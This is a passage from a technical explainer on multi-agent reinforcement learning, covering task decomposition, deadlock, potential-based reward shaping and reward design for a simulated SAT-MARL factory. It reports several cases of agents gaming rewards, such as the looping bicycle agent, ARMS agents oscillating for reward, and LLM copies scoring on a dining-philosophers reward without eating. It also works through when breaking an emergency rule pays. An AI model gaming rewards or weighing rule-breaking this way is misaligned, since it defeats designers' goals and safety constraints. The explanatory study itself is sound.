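Designers can sometimes detect a bad split before any agent acts. *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2009) represents a global specification as an automaton, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to the next. The split is sound if the agents' local automata, running in parallel, behave exactly like the global one. The paper shows by counterexample that some specifications have no sound split, so a mismatch is not always due to the designer's carelessness. It also gives an exact condition for when a specification can be soundly split between two agents. *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata* (Karimadini and Lin, 2011) extends this condition to any finite number of agents.

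A recent example comes from Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*. During a flood, Agent 1 must close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, in either order. Agent 2 must wait for the door and then start a generator. The generator must not start before the pipe is closed, but Agent 2 cannot observe the pipe. Suppose the door opens first, then the generator starts, and only then does Agent 1 close the pipe:

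| Specification | Events it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's | Door, pipe | Met |
| Agent 2's | Door, generator | Met |
| The team's | Door, generator, pipe | Broken, because the generator started during the flood |

This is a purer case than the doorway, because both agents meet their local specifications during the joint run. The standard check rejects the split. Corazza and colleagues relax the check by adding facts about the environment. In their gridworld, a one-way ramp keeps Agent 1 from returning to the pipe once it has unlocked the door. The harmful order therefore can't occur, so the split is safe. Agents that trained separately on this task converged in about a tenth as many steps as a central controller.

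When a split passes either check, the agents' individual success rates also put limits on the team's. If agent i completes its own task with probability Vᵢ, the team's probability V satisfies

max(0, V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, Vₙ)

The upper limit holds because the team needs every agent to succeed. The lower limit is the worst case, where no two agents fail in the same episode, so their failure rates add up. Two agents that each succeed 95 per cent of the time will succeed as a team between 90 and 95 per cent of the time. For eight such agents, the team's rate could be as low as 60 per cent.

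These limits would not have protected the two robots in the doorway. Corazza and colleagues assume that an agent's movements depend only on its own state and actions and the events it can sense. In a doorway, whether one robot can move also depends on where the other is standing. The check can detect events that happen in the wrong order, but it can't detect physical obstruction unless the designer models it as an event.

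Another obstacle is that the combined automaton grows exponentially with the number of agents. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) avoids building it by sampling combinations of subtasks, keeping the compatible ones and assembling a team plan from them step by step.

### Handling deadlock while the robots run

Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, distinguishes three strategies: prevention, avoidance, and detection with recovery. The repairs in the two-rooms task are prevention, since they rule out one particular jam beforehand. For detection, the designer needs to know only how to recognise a jam, not where one will occur.

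Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, tested detection on simulated robots that had to swap sides through a doorway or a single-lane corridor. The robots' learned policy already took neighbours into account. Its reward increased with progress towards the goal and decreased for collisions and for courses likely to end in one. A run counted as a success only if every robot reached its goal within 1,000 steps without a collision.

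The added detector raises an alarm when a robot and its neighbour have both slowed down and the neighbour is making no progress, when a robot takes too long to reach its next waypoint, or when two robots are about to collide. A planner then computes a joint route for the robots near the jam. They follow it using the same learned policy, then each resumes its own route.

| Successful runs | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
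|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway, learned policy alone | 15.6% | 48.0% | 39.3% |
| Doorway, with detection and planning | 100% | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Corridor, learned policy alone | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Corridor, with detection and planning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports 100 runs per setting, which is inconsistent with rates such as 15.63 per cent, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the gap is far too large for this to matter much. Wang and colleagues also prove that their method clears a jam in finitely many steps if a joint route exists, each connected part of the local grid has at least two free cells, and the learned policy follows the route.

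Detection works only for failures with a recognisable symptom. An alarm for slow robots would miss the agent that trails behind in the coin task, because that agent never stops moving, but an alarm for agents that reach no targets might catch it.

Learning can also help with deadlock directly. In *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025) trained a planner to choose how agents pass each other, so that two agents in mirrored positions do not keep making matching moves. In Müller's simulated warehouses and factories, learned policies beat rule-based methods in complex, congested layouts, especially when the robots had trained together. Simple rules remained competitive where there was room to manoeuvre and needed less computation.

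Language models show the same weakness in the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, they are deadlocked and nobody can eat. *DPBench* (2026) tested groups of five copies of the same model. When all five acted at the same time, deadlock rates ranged from 25 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13 per cent for random moves. When they took turns, most models coordinated well. A change of protocol cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 90 per cent to zero, which suggests that the rules of interaction can matter as much as the ability of each agent.

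Agents can earn a reward for avoiding deadlock without completing their task. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) used a reward that included a bonus for avoiding deadlock, whether or not any agent ate. Five copies of Mistral-Small 24B earned a mean reward of 0.827 without producing a single meal. The researchers recommend reporting deadlocks and meals alongside the reward.

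### The link to ISO 21448

Altmann and colleagues describe emergent failure in the terms of the safety standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard covers hazards that arise although no component has broken down. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake hard on a motorway. The standard lists two causes of such hazards. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, such as an incomplete rule for the distance to the car in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range.

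A mismatch between F̂ and F* roughly corresponds to an insufficiency of specification, and a policy that falls short of F̂ᵢ roughly corresponds to a performance insufficiency. Altmann and colleagues therefore treat the mismatch as a fault in the system, even when every agent works as designed.

The standard covers road vehicles in series production, not factory robots. It also concerns risks of harm, whereas an agent that gathers no coins only wastes time. But its term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" suits teams well. It means a weakness in one element that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses in others. For example, each robot's blindness to the other is harmless until the two meet in the doorway.

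ISO 21448 also covers the failures that the gridworld repairs do not address. It has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and the 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring after release. One example it gives of a validation target is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. A comparable test for a team of robots would run all of them together in many unfamiliar layouts and count jams, collisions and idle robots.

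## What potential-based reward shaping guarantees

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they gave the agent a bonus for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It received the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the way back.

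In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the failure in a 20-by-20 grid. Their agent received a reward for reaching the far corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead there. Its performance got worse over 100 episodes because it found a cycle of moves that let it collect the bonus repeatedly.

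For example, suppose an agent riding a bicycle can go from A to B to C, each closer to the goal than the last. From C it can either ride on to the goal, which earns 100, or return to A. All other moves have a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The designer can encourage progress with a flat bonus of 3, or by assigning each position a number, called its potential, and giving the agent the potential of the position it enters minus that of the position it leaves. The potentials in this example are 0 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C.

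| Move | Step cost | Flat bonus | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B to C | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| C back to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap | −3 | 6 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the direct ride earns 104 and each lap beforehand adds 3, so ten laps followed by the goal earn 134. With the potentials, the agent loses on the way back to A exactly the shaping reward it gained on the way to C, so a lap adds only its step penalties. If the goal has a potential of 0, shaping also subtracts 6 on the last move, and the direct ride earns 98, the same as without shaping.

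A potential would also have closed the loophole in the StarCraft benchmark, where agents earned reward by repeatedly stripping the same enemy's shield. Suppose winning is the only original reward and the potential is the negative of the enemies' total remaining health and shields. Without discounting, an agent then earns 50 for stripping 50 shield points and loses 50 when the shield regenerates.

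### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer chooses any function Φ that gives each state a potential, and adds the following term to the reward for a move from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem guarantees that a policy is optimal with this term if and only if it is optimal without it, even if the potential is misleading.

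To see why, follow the agent through any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ⋯

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later potential. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only its two ends remain:

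γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 and the first term vanishes, provided the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer makes the first term vanish by giving the final state a potential of 0. Either way, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) in total. The agent cannot choose the state it starts in, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In the bicycle loop with γ = 0.9, the three shaping terms are 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and their discounted sum is 2.7 + 2.16 − 4.86 = 0.

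The original proof uses the Bellman equation instead. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives its result as

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The shaping lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the equation holds for any policy, not just an optimal one. A policy that falls 2 short of the best possible return with shaping therefore also falls 2 short without it. This matters because training often stops before it reaches an optimal policy.

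In the second half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues show that every shaping term that is not potential-based changes the optimal behaviour in some environment. Such a term may be harmless in other environments, but the designer needs to know more about the environment to rule out suboptimal policies.

The proof in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) again uses only three states. An agent can go from the first state to the third directly or through the second. If each move earns a bonus of 3, without discounting, the detour collects a bonus of 6 and the direct route 3. If the direct route is better by 1.5 under the original reward, the bonus reverses the order, because the detour now earns 6 in total and the direct route 4.5. If the direct route is better by 10, it still earns more, with 13 against 6.

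The theorem does not show which potential will speed up learning. Ng and colleagues recommend a potential that approximates the best return obtainable from each state. If the potential matched that return exactly, the best action in every state would have a shaped value of 0 and every worse action a negative value, so the agent could judge an action by its immediate result.

Klassen describes a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time; otherwise the agent goes in a random direction. An agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so a state d squares away has a value of roughly −d/0.8. With this potential, a step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of 1.25. The average shaping reward per attempted move towards the goal is about 1, which cancels the −1 for the step.

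### Shaping as a first guess

A Q-learning agent starts with an initial estimate for every action value. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates for all actions in state s. The following table compares the two for one ride from B to C, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5:

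| | Shaping reward | Raised initial estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimate for the move | 0 | 3 |
| Reward | −1 + 2.4 = 1.4 | −1 |
| Discounted value of C | 0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
| Target | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Target minus old estimate | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| New estimate | 0.7 | 3.7 |

Both estimates rise by 0.7, so the gap between them stays at 3, the potential of B. The gap is the same for every action in B, so both agents rank the actions identically and behave alike under any rule that depends only on differences between action values, such as taking the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise.

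A potential is therefore a first guess about the value of each state, which the agent corrects through experience. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the number of steps the agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For an agent that stores its values in a table, he recommends setting the initial estimates directly. The equivalence is less exact for a DQN, where one update changes the estimates for many states. It is also hard to give a neural network chosen initial values for every state, so a shaping reward is the more practical way to supply the guess.

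### Nash equilibria in teams

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In symbols,

Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every policy πᵢ

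where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ* stands for the other agents' equilibrium policies. In the corridor game from the first section, it is an equilibrium for robot A to enter and robot B to wait. If A waited instead, its reward would fall from 5 to 0, and if B entered, its reward would fall from 5 to −5. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i faces a single-agent problem in which the shaping terms telescope. Shaping therefore lowers the return of each of its policies by the same Φᵢ(s₀), so its best responses stay the same. Each agent can have its own potential, or none. Lu and colleagues proved the same result and its converse,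 that any other form of shaping changes the equilibria of some game.

But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a two-agent game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe option, with a reward of 9, and a coordination stage, where each agent picks one of two actions. They receive 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they differ. In equilibrium, either agent 1 takes the safe option, both agents pick the first action, or both pick the second.

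Matching gives the highest reward but is hard to learn. If Agent 2 matches with probability p, the expected reward from the coordination stage is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This exceeds the reward of 9 for playing safe only if p is above 0.95, so Agent 1 has a reason to play safe until the two agents match almost every time.

Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learning agents 100 times in each condition. Without shaping, the agents ended up matching 72 per cent of the time. With a potential that was high in the coordination stage and highest after a match, they matched 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the highest potential to the state after a mismatch, the agents settled on the safe option and never matched. The misleading potential probably caused early mismatches, which taught Agent 1 to avoid the coordination stage, where the pair could have learned to match.

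Even this potential did not make the agents settle on mismatching, because mismatching is not an equilibrium with or without the shaping. The agents did learn to mismatch when given a bonus that was not potential-based. It paid 10 for entering the coordination stage and 30 for a mismatch, so mismatching earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for playing safe.

Devlin (2013) concludes in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that shaped agents may learn a different behaviour, but only one they could also have learned without shaping. This assumes that learning settles on an equilibrium, which depends on the learning algorithm.

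### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the shaping term using the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. If an agent learns with γ = 0.9 but receives the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the three shaping terms in the bicycle loop are 3, 3 and −6. Discounting reduces the late deduction more than the early gains, so the sum is 3 + 2.7 − 4.86 = 0.84, and the agent again gets a net reward for every lap. In general, this mistake gives the agent an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at each step, which encourages it to stay in states with a high potential.

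The potential must also be 0 when an episode ends. Otherwise, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return, and the agent can gain by choosing where or when to finish. Suppose a robot is in a state with a potential of 3. It can stand still forever for a return of 0, or drive into a machine, which gives a reward of −2 and ends the episode. The crash site is close to the goal and has a potential of 6.

| Return with γ = 0.9 | Stand still | Crash |
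|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0 | −2 |
| Shaping, final potential set to 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Shaping, final potential left at 6 | −3 | 0.4 |

With a final potential of 0, crashing remains 2 worse than standing still. If the designer forgets to reset the potential to 0, the crash earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, which more than offsets the penalty for the damage.

Finally, the original reward must already express what the designer wants, because potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of any reward, including a flawed one. The boat in CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets. If OpenAI had kept those points and added a potential for progress around the course, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing the race, by the same margin. To change that, the designer would have to remove the points from the original reward.

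### Automatic shaping

Designing a good potential requires knowledge of the task, so some researchers generate the shaping during training, and a state's potential can then change while the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantees still hold if the shaping uses the potential each state had when the agent visited it, because the sum then telescopes as before.

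One extreme test used a maze in which every state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered it. The agent still learned the shortest route, which takes 41 steps, though more slowly than without shaping. In a version of the coordination game where the safe option gave a reward of 5, random potentials made pairs match more often. Shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to setting initial estimates, because these can't account for later changes in the potential.

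*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to supply the potential for simulated football teams of 11 players. The program draws the current positions as a picture, and the potential is the model CLIP's score for how well the picture fits a written instruction, such as one describing a coordinated attack by the blue team. Every 50 rounds of training, a second model processes a replay and selects the next instruction from a fixed list. The original reward is 1 for a goal, and episodes last up to 3,000 steps.

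Teams using the method won more matches than teams using the algorithms Ma and colleagues compared it with, especially against the harder opponent. Against that opponent, teams without the method often got stuck with one player dribbling towards the goal while the others gathered near the edge of the pitch. When the researchers kept the same instruction throughout training, the instruction affected the style of play. An instruction to attack led to more shots, and one to dribble well led to more passes.

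The theorem does not rule out such effects, since different styles may earn similar returns and training in so large a game is unlikely to reach an optimum. The theorem holds for a potential of any size, but size also affected the results. A weight of 0.5 worked best. With a weight of 1, the shaping overwhelmed the rare rewards for goals and the team won less often.

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) replace the original reward instead of adding a potential to it. Their method, Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems, trains a neural network to give a reward at every step. It samples pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour and adjusts the network so that the stretch with the higher original reward also gets the higher learned reward. Training alternates between improving the network and the agents' policies.

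Abboud and Gal prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if the environment has no randomness and the learned reward ranks all possible courses of events exactly as the original does. In a random environment, preserving the ranking is not enough. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, and the learned reward changes the 1 to 9. The order is unchanged, but a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes, worth 5 on average, was better than the middle outcome and is now worse. A trained network will also rarely reproduce the ranking perfectly, so the proof motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

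The researchers tested ARMS on agents that had to reach a series of targets in a grid with obstacles. Agents earned 0.01 for each waypoint they entered on a planned route, but received the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. The comparison included a potential based on distance to the target. The following results are for agents trained with independent PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm:

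| | Agents | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, low exploration | 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| | 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| | 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| Collisions per step on new maps, high exploration | 8 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| | 16 | 2.88 | 2.96 | 1.96 |
| | 32 | 7.77 | 6.62 | 4.27 |

The ARMS agents earned these high rewards while rarely reaching a target. At the low exploration setting, a team of 16 reached about one target every two episodes. The agents had learned to move back and forth, which earned a small reward about half the time. Abboud and Gal blame insufficient exploration, and when they increased it, a team of the same size reached about eight targets per episode. They give these figures only for ARMS, so it is unclear how many targets the other teams reached.

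The original reward also contributed to the problem. It rewarded entering a waypoint but did not penalize stepping back, much like the first bicycle reward. Even a shaping method that preserved this reward's equilibria exactly would have preserved the flaw.

### What a potential cannot forbid

Potential-based shaping is safe to add because it does not change which policies are best. For the same reason, it cannot enforce a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more under the original reward, it still does after shaping.

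Robots in the factory finish sooner if they break the rule to freeze during an emergency signal. Suppose the state records whether a robot has broken this rule, and the designer gives all states after a violation a potential of −5. With γ = 0.9, the robot receives a shaping reward of −4.5 when it breaks the rule. It then receives 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 at each later step until the last step of the episode, when the potential returns to 0 and it receives 5. Discounted back to the moment of the violation, these later rewards add up to exactly 4.5. They cancel the penalty, so the robot still gains from finishing sooner.

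If the designer leaves the final potential at −5, part of the penalty remains. This violates the condition on final states, and the remainder is an ordinary penalty that can change the optimal policy. The designer needs such a penalty to enforce a hard constraint, because agents gain by breaking it. The penalty must be part of the reward that defines the task, and its weight must be large enough for the penalty to exceed the gain.

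Potentials are better suited to soft constraints, such as the factory's rule against colliding, which agents have no incentive to break. A potential for keeping clear of other robots could help the agents learn sooner to avoid collisions. In *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) used a similar idea to encourage players in KeepAway, a simulated football task, to keep a minimum distance from their teammates. Such a potential guides exploration, but if moving closer earns more reward, agents that learn well will eventually do so.

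In a team, a potential can also steer agents towards a safer equilibrium, but it cannot create one that the original reward lacks. In the corridor, for example, it could favour letting the robot with the fragile load go first. But the coordination game shows that agents can still end up in an equilibrium the designer did not intend.

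## Turning a factory's requirements into a reward function

### The smart factory

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz and colleagues, December 2020) simulates a plant that makes goods in lots of one, so every item may need different processing. The plant is a 5-by-5 grid of machines of various types. Each robot carries one item with a list of tasks, and each task requires a particular type of machine. The tasks are grouped into buckets. The list [{9, 12}, {3, 10}] means that the robot must first visit machines of types 9 and 12, in either order, and then types 3 and 10, also in either order. Some types occur more than once in the grid, so the robot may also have to choose between machines.

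At each step, a robot can move left, right, up or down, join the queue at its current machine, or do nothing. A machine processes one item per step, and a robot can't do anything else while it is in a queue. Each finished task disappears from the list, and the item is complete once the list is empty.

Much of the difficulty comes from a lack of space. Robots can move only along fixed paths between neighbouring cells. The entry on the left and the exit on the right can each hold the whole team, four well-connected cells can each hold half of it, and every other cell can hold one robot. Two robots that meet head-on inside the grid can therefore pass each other only at the four larger cells. A robot that tries to enter a full cell, or to move where there is no path, stays where it is.

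Ritz and colleagues tried several layouts and reported results for the hardest one. Up to eight robots start together at the entry. Each robot has two buckets of two random tasks and should drive to the exit after finishing them. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. They spread machines of the same type evenly over the grid to keep the problem solvable for eight robots, although a real factory might group them.

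The design goes back to *Leveraging Statistical Multi-Agent Online Planning with Emergent Value Function Approximation* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2018). In its factory, robots started at random positions, and machines failed to process an item one time in ten. The team's running score rose by 1 for each finished task and by another 1 for each completed item. It fell by 0.25 for each machine operation and by 0.1 per step for each unfinished item. The reward at each step was the change in this score. Ritz and colleagues also used a running score and added terms for the robots' behavior.

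### From requirements to reward terms

Ritz and colleagues argue that blocking forbidden moves is not enough to enforce good conduct in a team. If several robots need the same exit, blocking individual moves may prevent collisions, but it gives the robots no reason to learn to take turns, and they may deadlock. Their simulation therefore lets the robots attempt any forbidden action and penalizes each attempt.

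| Requirement | What the simulation counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the item | Completed items | +α |
| Make progress on the item | Finished tasks | +β |
| Be quick | Steps | −δ |
| Use only the machine types the tasks need | Machine uses | −ζ |
| Stay on the paths | Moves where there is no path | −η |
| Do not collide | Moves into a full cell | −θ |
| Freeze during an emergency signal | Violations of the signal | −ι |

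The weighted counts add up to a potential function:

Φ(s) = α · items completed + β · tasks finished − δ · steps − ζ · machine uses − η · path violations − θ · collisions − ι · emergency violations

The reward for a step is the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If a robot tries to enter a full cell, the step count and the collision count each rise by 1, so the robot receives −δ − θ. The simulation computes a separate potential for each robot under independent DQN but a single potential for the whole team under VDN and QMIX, so those two algorithms have to attribute each penalty to the robot that caused it.

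None of the counts can go down. A robot can't undo a collision by moving back, and it can't earn the reward for a task twice, because the finished task is no longer on its list. It therefore can't collect task rewards in a loop, as the boat in CoastRunners did by hitting targets that kept reappearing. With four tasks, a robot can earn at most 4β in task rewards, however long it drives.

Some requirements have no reward term of their own. Ritz and colleagues want the system to be robust to unexpected events, but none of the counts in the reward measures this. No term rewards a robot for driving to the exit either, because an item is complete as soon as its list is empty. The penalty for each step could encourage the robot to leave, but only if its steps are counted until it reaches the exit. In the 2018 factory, the time penalty stopped when the item was complete.

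### The seven reward schemes

Ritz and colleagues combined the terms into seven schemes. The published version of the paper gives the following weights, where a dash means that the scheme leaves the term out:

| Bonus or charge for each | r0 | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | rx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed item (α) | +5.0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Finished task (β) | – | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
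| Step (δ) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Machine use (ζ) | – | – | −0.2 | – | – | −0.2 | 0, later −0.2 |
| Path violation (η) | – | – | – | −0.1 | – | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Collision (θ) | – | – | – | – | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0, later −0.4 |
| Emergency violation (ι) | – | – | – | – | – | −1.0 | 0, later −1.0 |

Schemes r0 and r1 contain only the functional goal of finishing items quickly. Under r0, a robot receives only a penalty for each step until its item is complete. Under r1, it receives a reward after each task, which gives it something to learn from much sooner. Schemes r2, r3 and r4 each add one rule of conduct to r1, so that the researchers could measure each rule's effect separately. Scheme r5 contains all the rules from the start, and rx phases most of them in during training.

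The change from r0 to r1 makes the reward denser, but it also changes what is rewarded. Suppose a team of eight has finished 24 of its 32 tasks when time runs out. Before step penalties, r1 gives the team 24, whether six items are complete and two untouched or each of the eight items lacks one task. Scheme r0 gives 30 in the first case and nothing in the second. If a customer can use only complete items, r0 is closer to the factory's goal, but r1 is easier to learn from.

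### One episode under each scheme

Take a single robot that finishes its four tasks in 20 steps. On the way it uses a machine five times, once at a machine of the wrong type. It also tries twice to leave the paths and once to enter a full cell. Without discounting, its return is

- 5.0 − 20 × 0.1 = 3.0 under r0
- 4 × 1.0 − 20 × 0.1 = 2.0 under r1
- 4.0 − 2.0 − 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 under r5

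If each of the four mistakes wasted one step, a robot that took the same route without making them would have finished in 16 steps with four machine uses.

| Scheme | With the mistakes | Without them | Gain from avoiding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| r1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| r2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| r3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| r4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| r5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Even r0 and r1 give the robot an incentive to avoid these mistakes, because each one delays it. Under r5 the incentive is three times as strong, and the penalty comes as soon as the robot makes the mistake. Under r1, a blocked step receives the same 0.1 penalty as a useful one, so the mistake lowers the total reward only by making the robot finish later.

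The formula penalizes every machine use, whether or not the task requires it. Under r5, the robot loses 1.0 for using machines, and 0.8 of that is for the four uses that its tasks required. Penalizing every use fits the general aim of reducing wear and the term's name, machine operation cost. But Ritz and colleagues state the rule as using only the machine types that the tasks need, and when they discuss their results, they describe the term as a punishment for queueing at the wrong machine. If the simulation penalized only wrong uses, the robot's return under r5 would be 1.2 instead of 0.4.

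The difference lowers the net reward for a finished task from 1.0 to 0.8, which matters for a robot that has not yet learned which machines it needs. It does not change which of two robots with complete items scores higher, since both lose the same amount for four necessary uses.

### Penalties as prices

The reward function adds all its terms together, so each weight determines how much its term counts relative to the others. Under r5, a collision is penalized as much as four steps, a machine use as much as two, and a path violation as much as one. Ignoring the emergency signal for one step is penalized as much as ten steps, which cancels the reward for finishing a task. A collision also wastes the step in which it happens, so its total penalty is 0.5.

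These penalties determine how much risk a robot should take. Suppose a robot wants to enter a cell that another robot may still occupy. It can wait one step, for a penalty of 0.1, after which the cell will certainly be free. Or it can try at once, with a probability p of colliding, and enter one step later if the attempt fails.

| | Wait | Try at once |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost under r1 | 0.1 | 0.1p |
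| Expected cost under r5 | 0.1 | 0.5p |

Under r1, trying is never worse than waiting, because a failed attempt loses only the step that the robot would have spent waiting. Under r5, the robot should wait if the chance of a collision is above 20 per cent. If the designer wants to lower that threshold to 5 per cent, the total loss from a collision has to be 2.0, so the collision penalty must be 1.9.

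The example also shows a limit of calling the collision rule a soft constraint. A robot gains nothing from a collision that is certain to happen, but it can gain by risking one, so rewarding speed alone does not eliminate collisions, even among well-trained robots.

Discounting changes the relative values of events that happen at different times. In most of their experiments, Ritz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95. A task finished 18 steps from now is then worth 0.95¹⁸, or about 0.4, so the penalty for an immediate collision cancels it out. The relative values of two events in the same step stay as listed.

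### When ignoring the emergency signal pays

The rule that robots must freeze is the simulation's only hard constraint, so the penalty for breaking it has to be larger than what a robot gains by doing so. The emergency experiment used no discounting, so the weights can be compared directly.

The gain from carrying on is usually small. If the signal lasts three steps, a robot that freezes finishes three steps later and loses 0.3, while one that carries on loses 3.0 in penalties. When freezing only delays the robot, any emergency penalty above the step cost of 0.1 would make freezing the better choice, and the chosen penalty is ten times that.

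The gain is larger near the end of an episode, when a delay can make the robot miss a task. Suppose the signal is active in the last step and the robot is standing at the right machine. If it joins the queue and the machine processes its item at once, it gains 1.0 for the task but loses 0.2 for the machine and 1.0 for the violation, which leaves it 0.2 worse off than if it had frozen. Without the machine penalty, the two choices would be equal.

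In general, breaking the rule for one step increases a robot's total reward if it saves more than ten steps. This could happen in a crowded factory, where a robot that enters a narrow passage during the signal might avoid waiting for a long line of robots to come through. A shared reward may make the threshold easier to reach. If the team's step count adds up the steps of all unfinished robots, a robot that breaks the rule for one step and saves seven others two steps each gains the team 1.4 for a penalty of 1.0. Ritz and colleagues ran the emergency experiment only with independent DQN, where each robot has its own reward.

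The break-even point also depends on reward terms unrelated to emergencies. Suppose a designer took r0, with its reward of 5.0 for a complete item, and added the emergency penalty of 1.0. A robot that would otherwise miss the 50-step limit could then ignore the signal for up to four steps and still gain more reward than it lost, and it would break even at five. A designer who raises the reward for production therefore has to check that the penalties are still large enough.

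### Why rx starts with few terms

Scheme rx begins with only the task reward, the step cost and the path penalty. The penalties for machine use, collisions and emergency violations start at 0, and the researchers raise them to the r5 values later. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a learner masters an easy version of a task before moving on to a harder one. In one experiment, the penalties changed after 2,000 and 3,000 of the 5,000 training episodes. In the emergency experiment, they changed once, at around episode 2,500.

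Ritz and colleagues suggest that some penalties are unsuitable at the start because they interfere with exploration. The machine charge is a good example. Suppose the factory has 15 machine types, as in Phan and colleagues' version, and an untrained robot has two different tasks in its current bucket. At a random machine, the chance that the type matches one of these tasks is 2 in 15, or about 13 per cent. The table gives the immediate reward for joining the queue there, leaving out the step cost, which is the same for every action:

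| | Without the machine charge | With the machine charge |
|---|---|---|
| Right machine | 1.0 | 0.8 |
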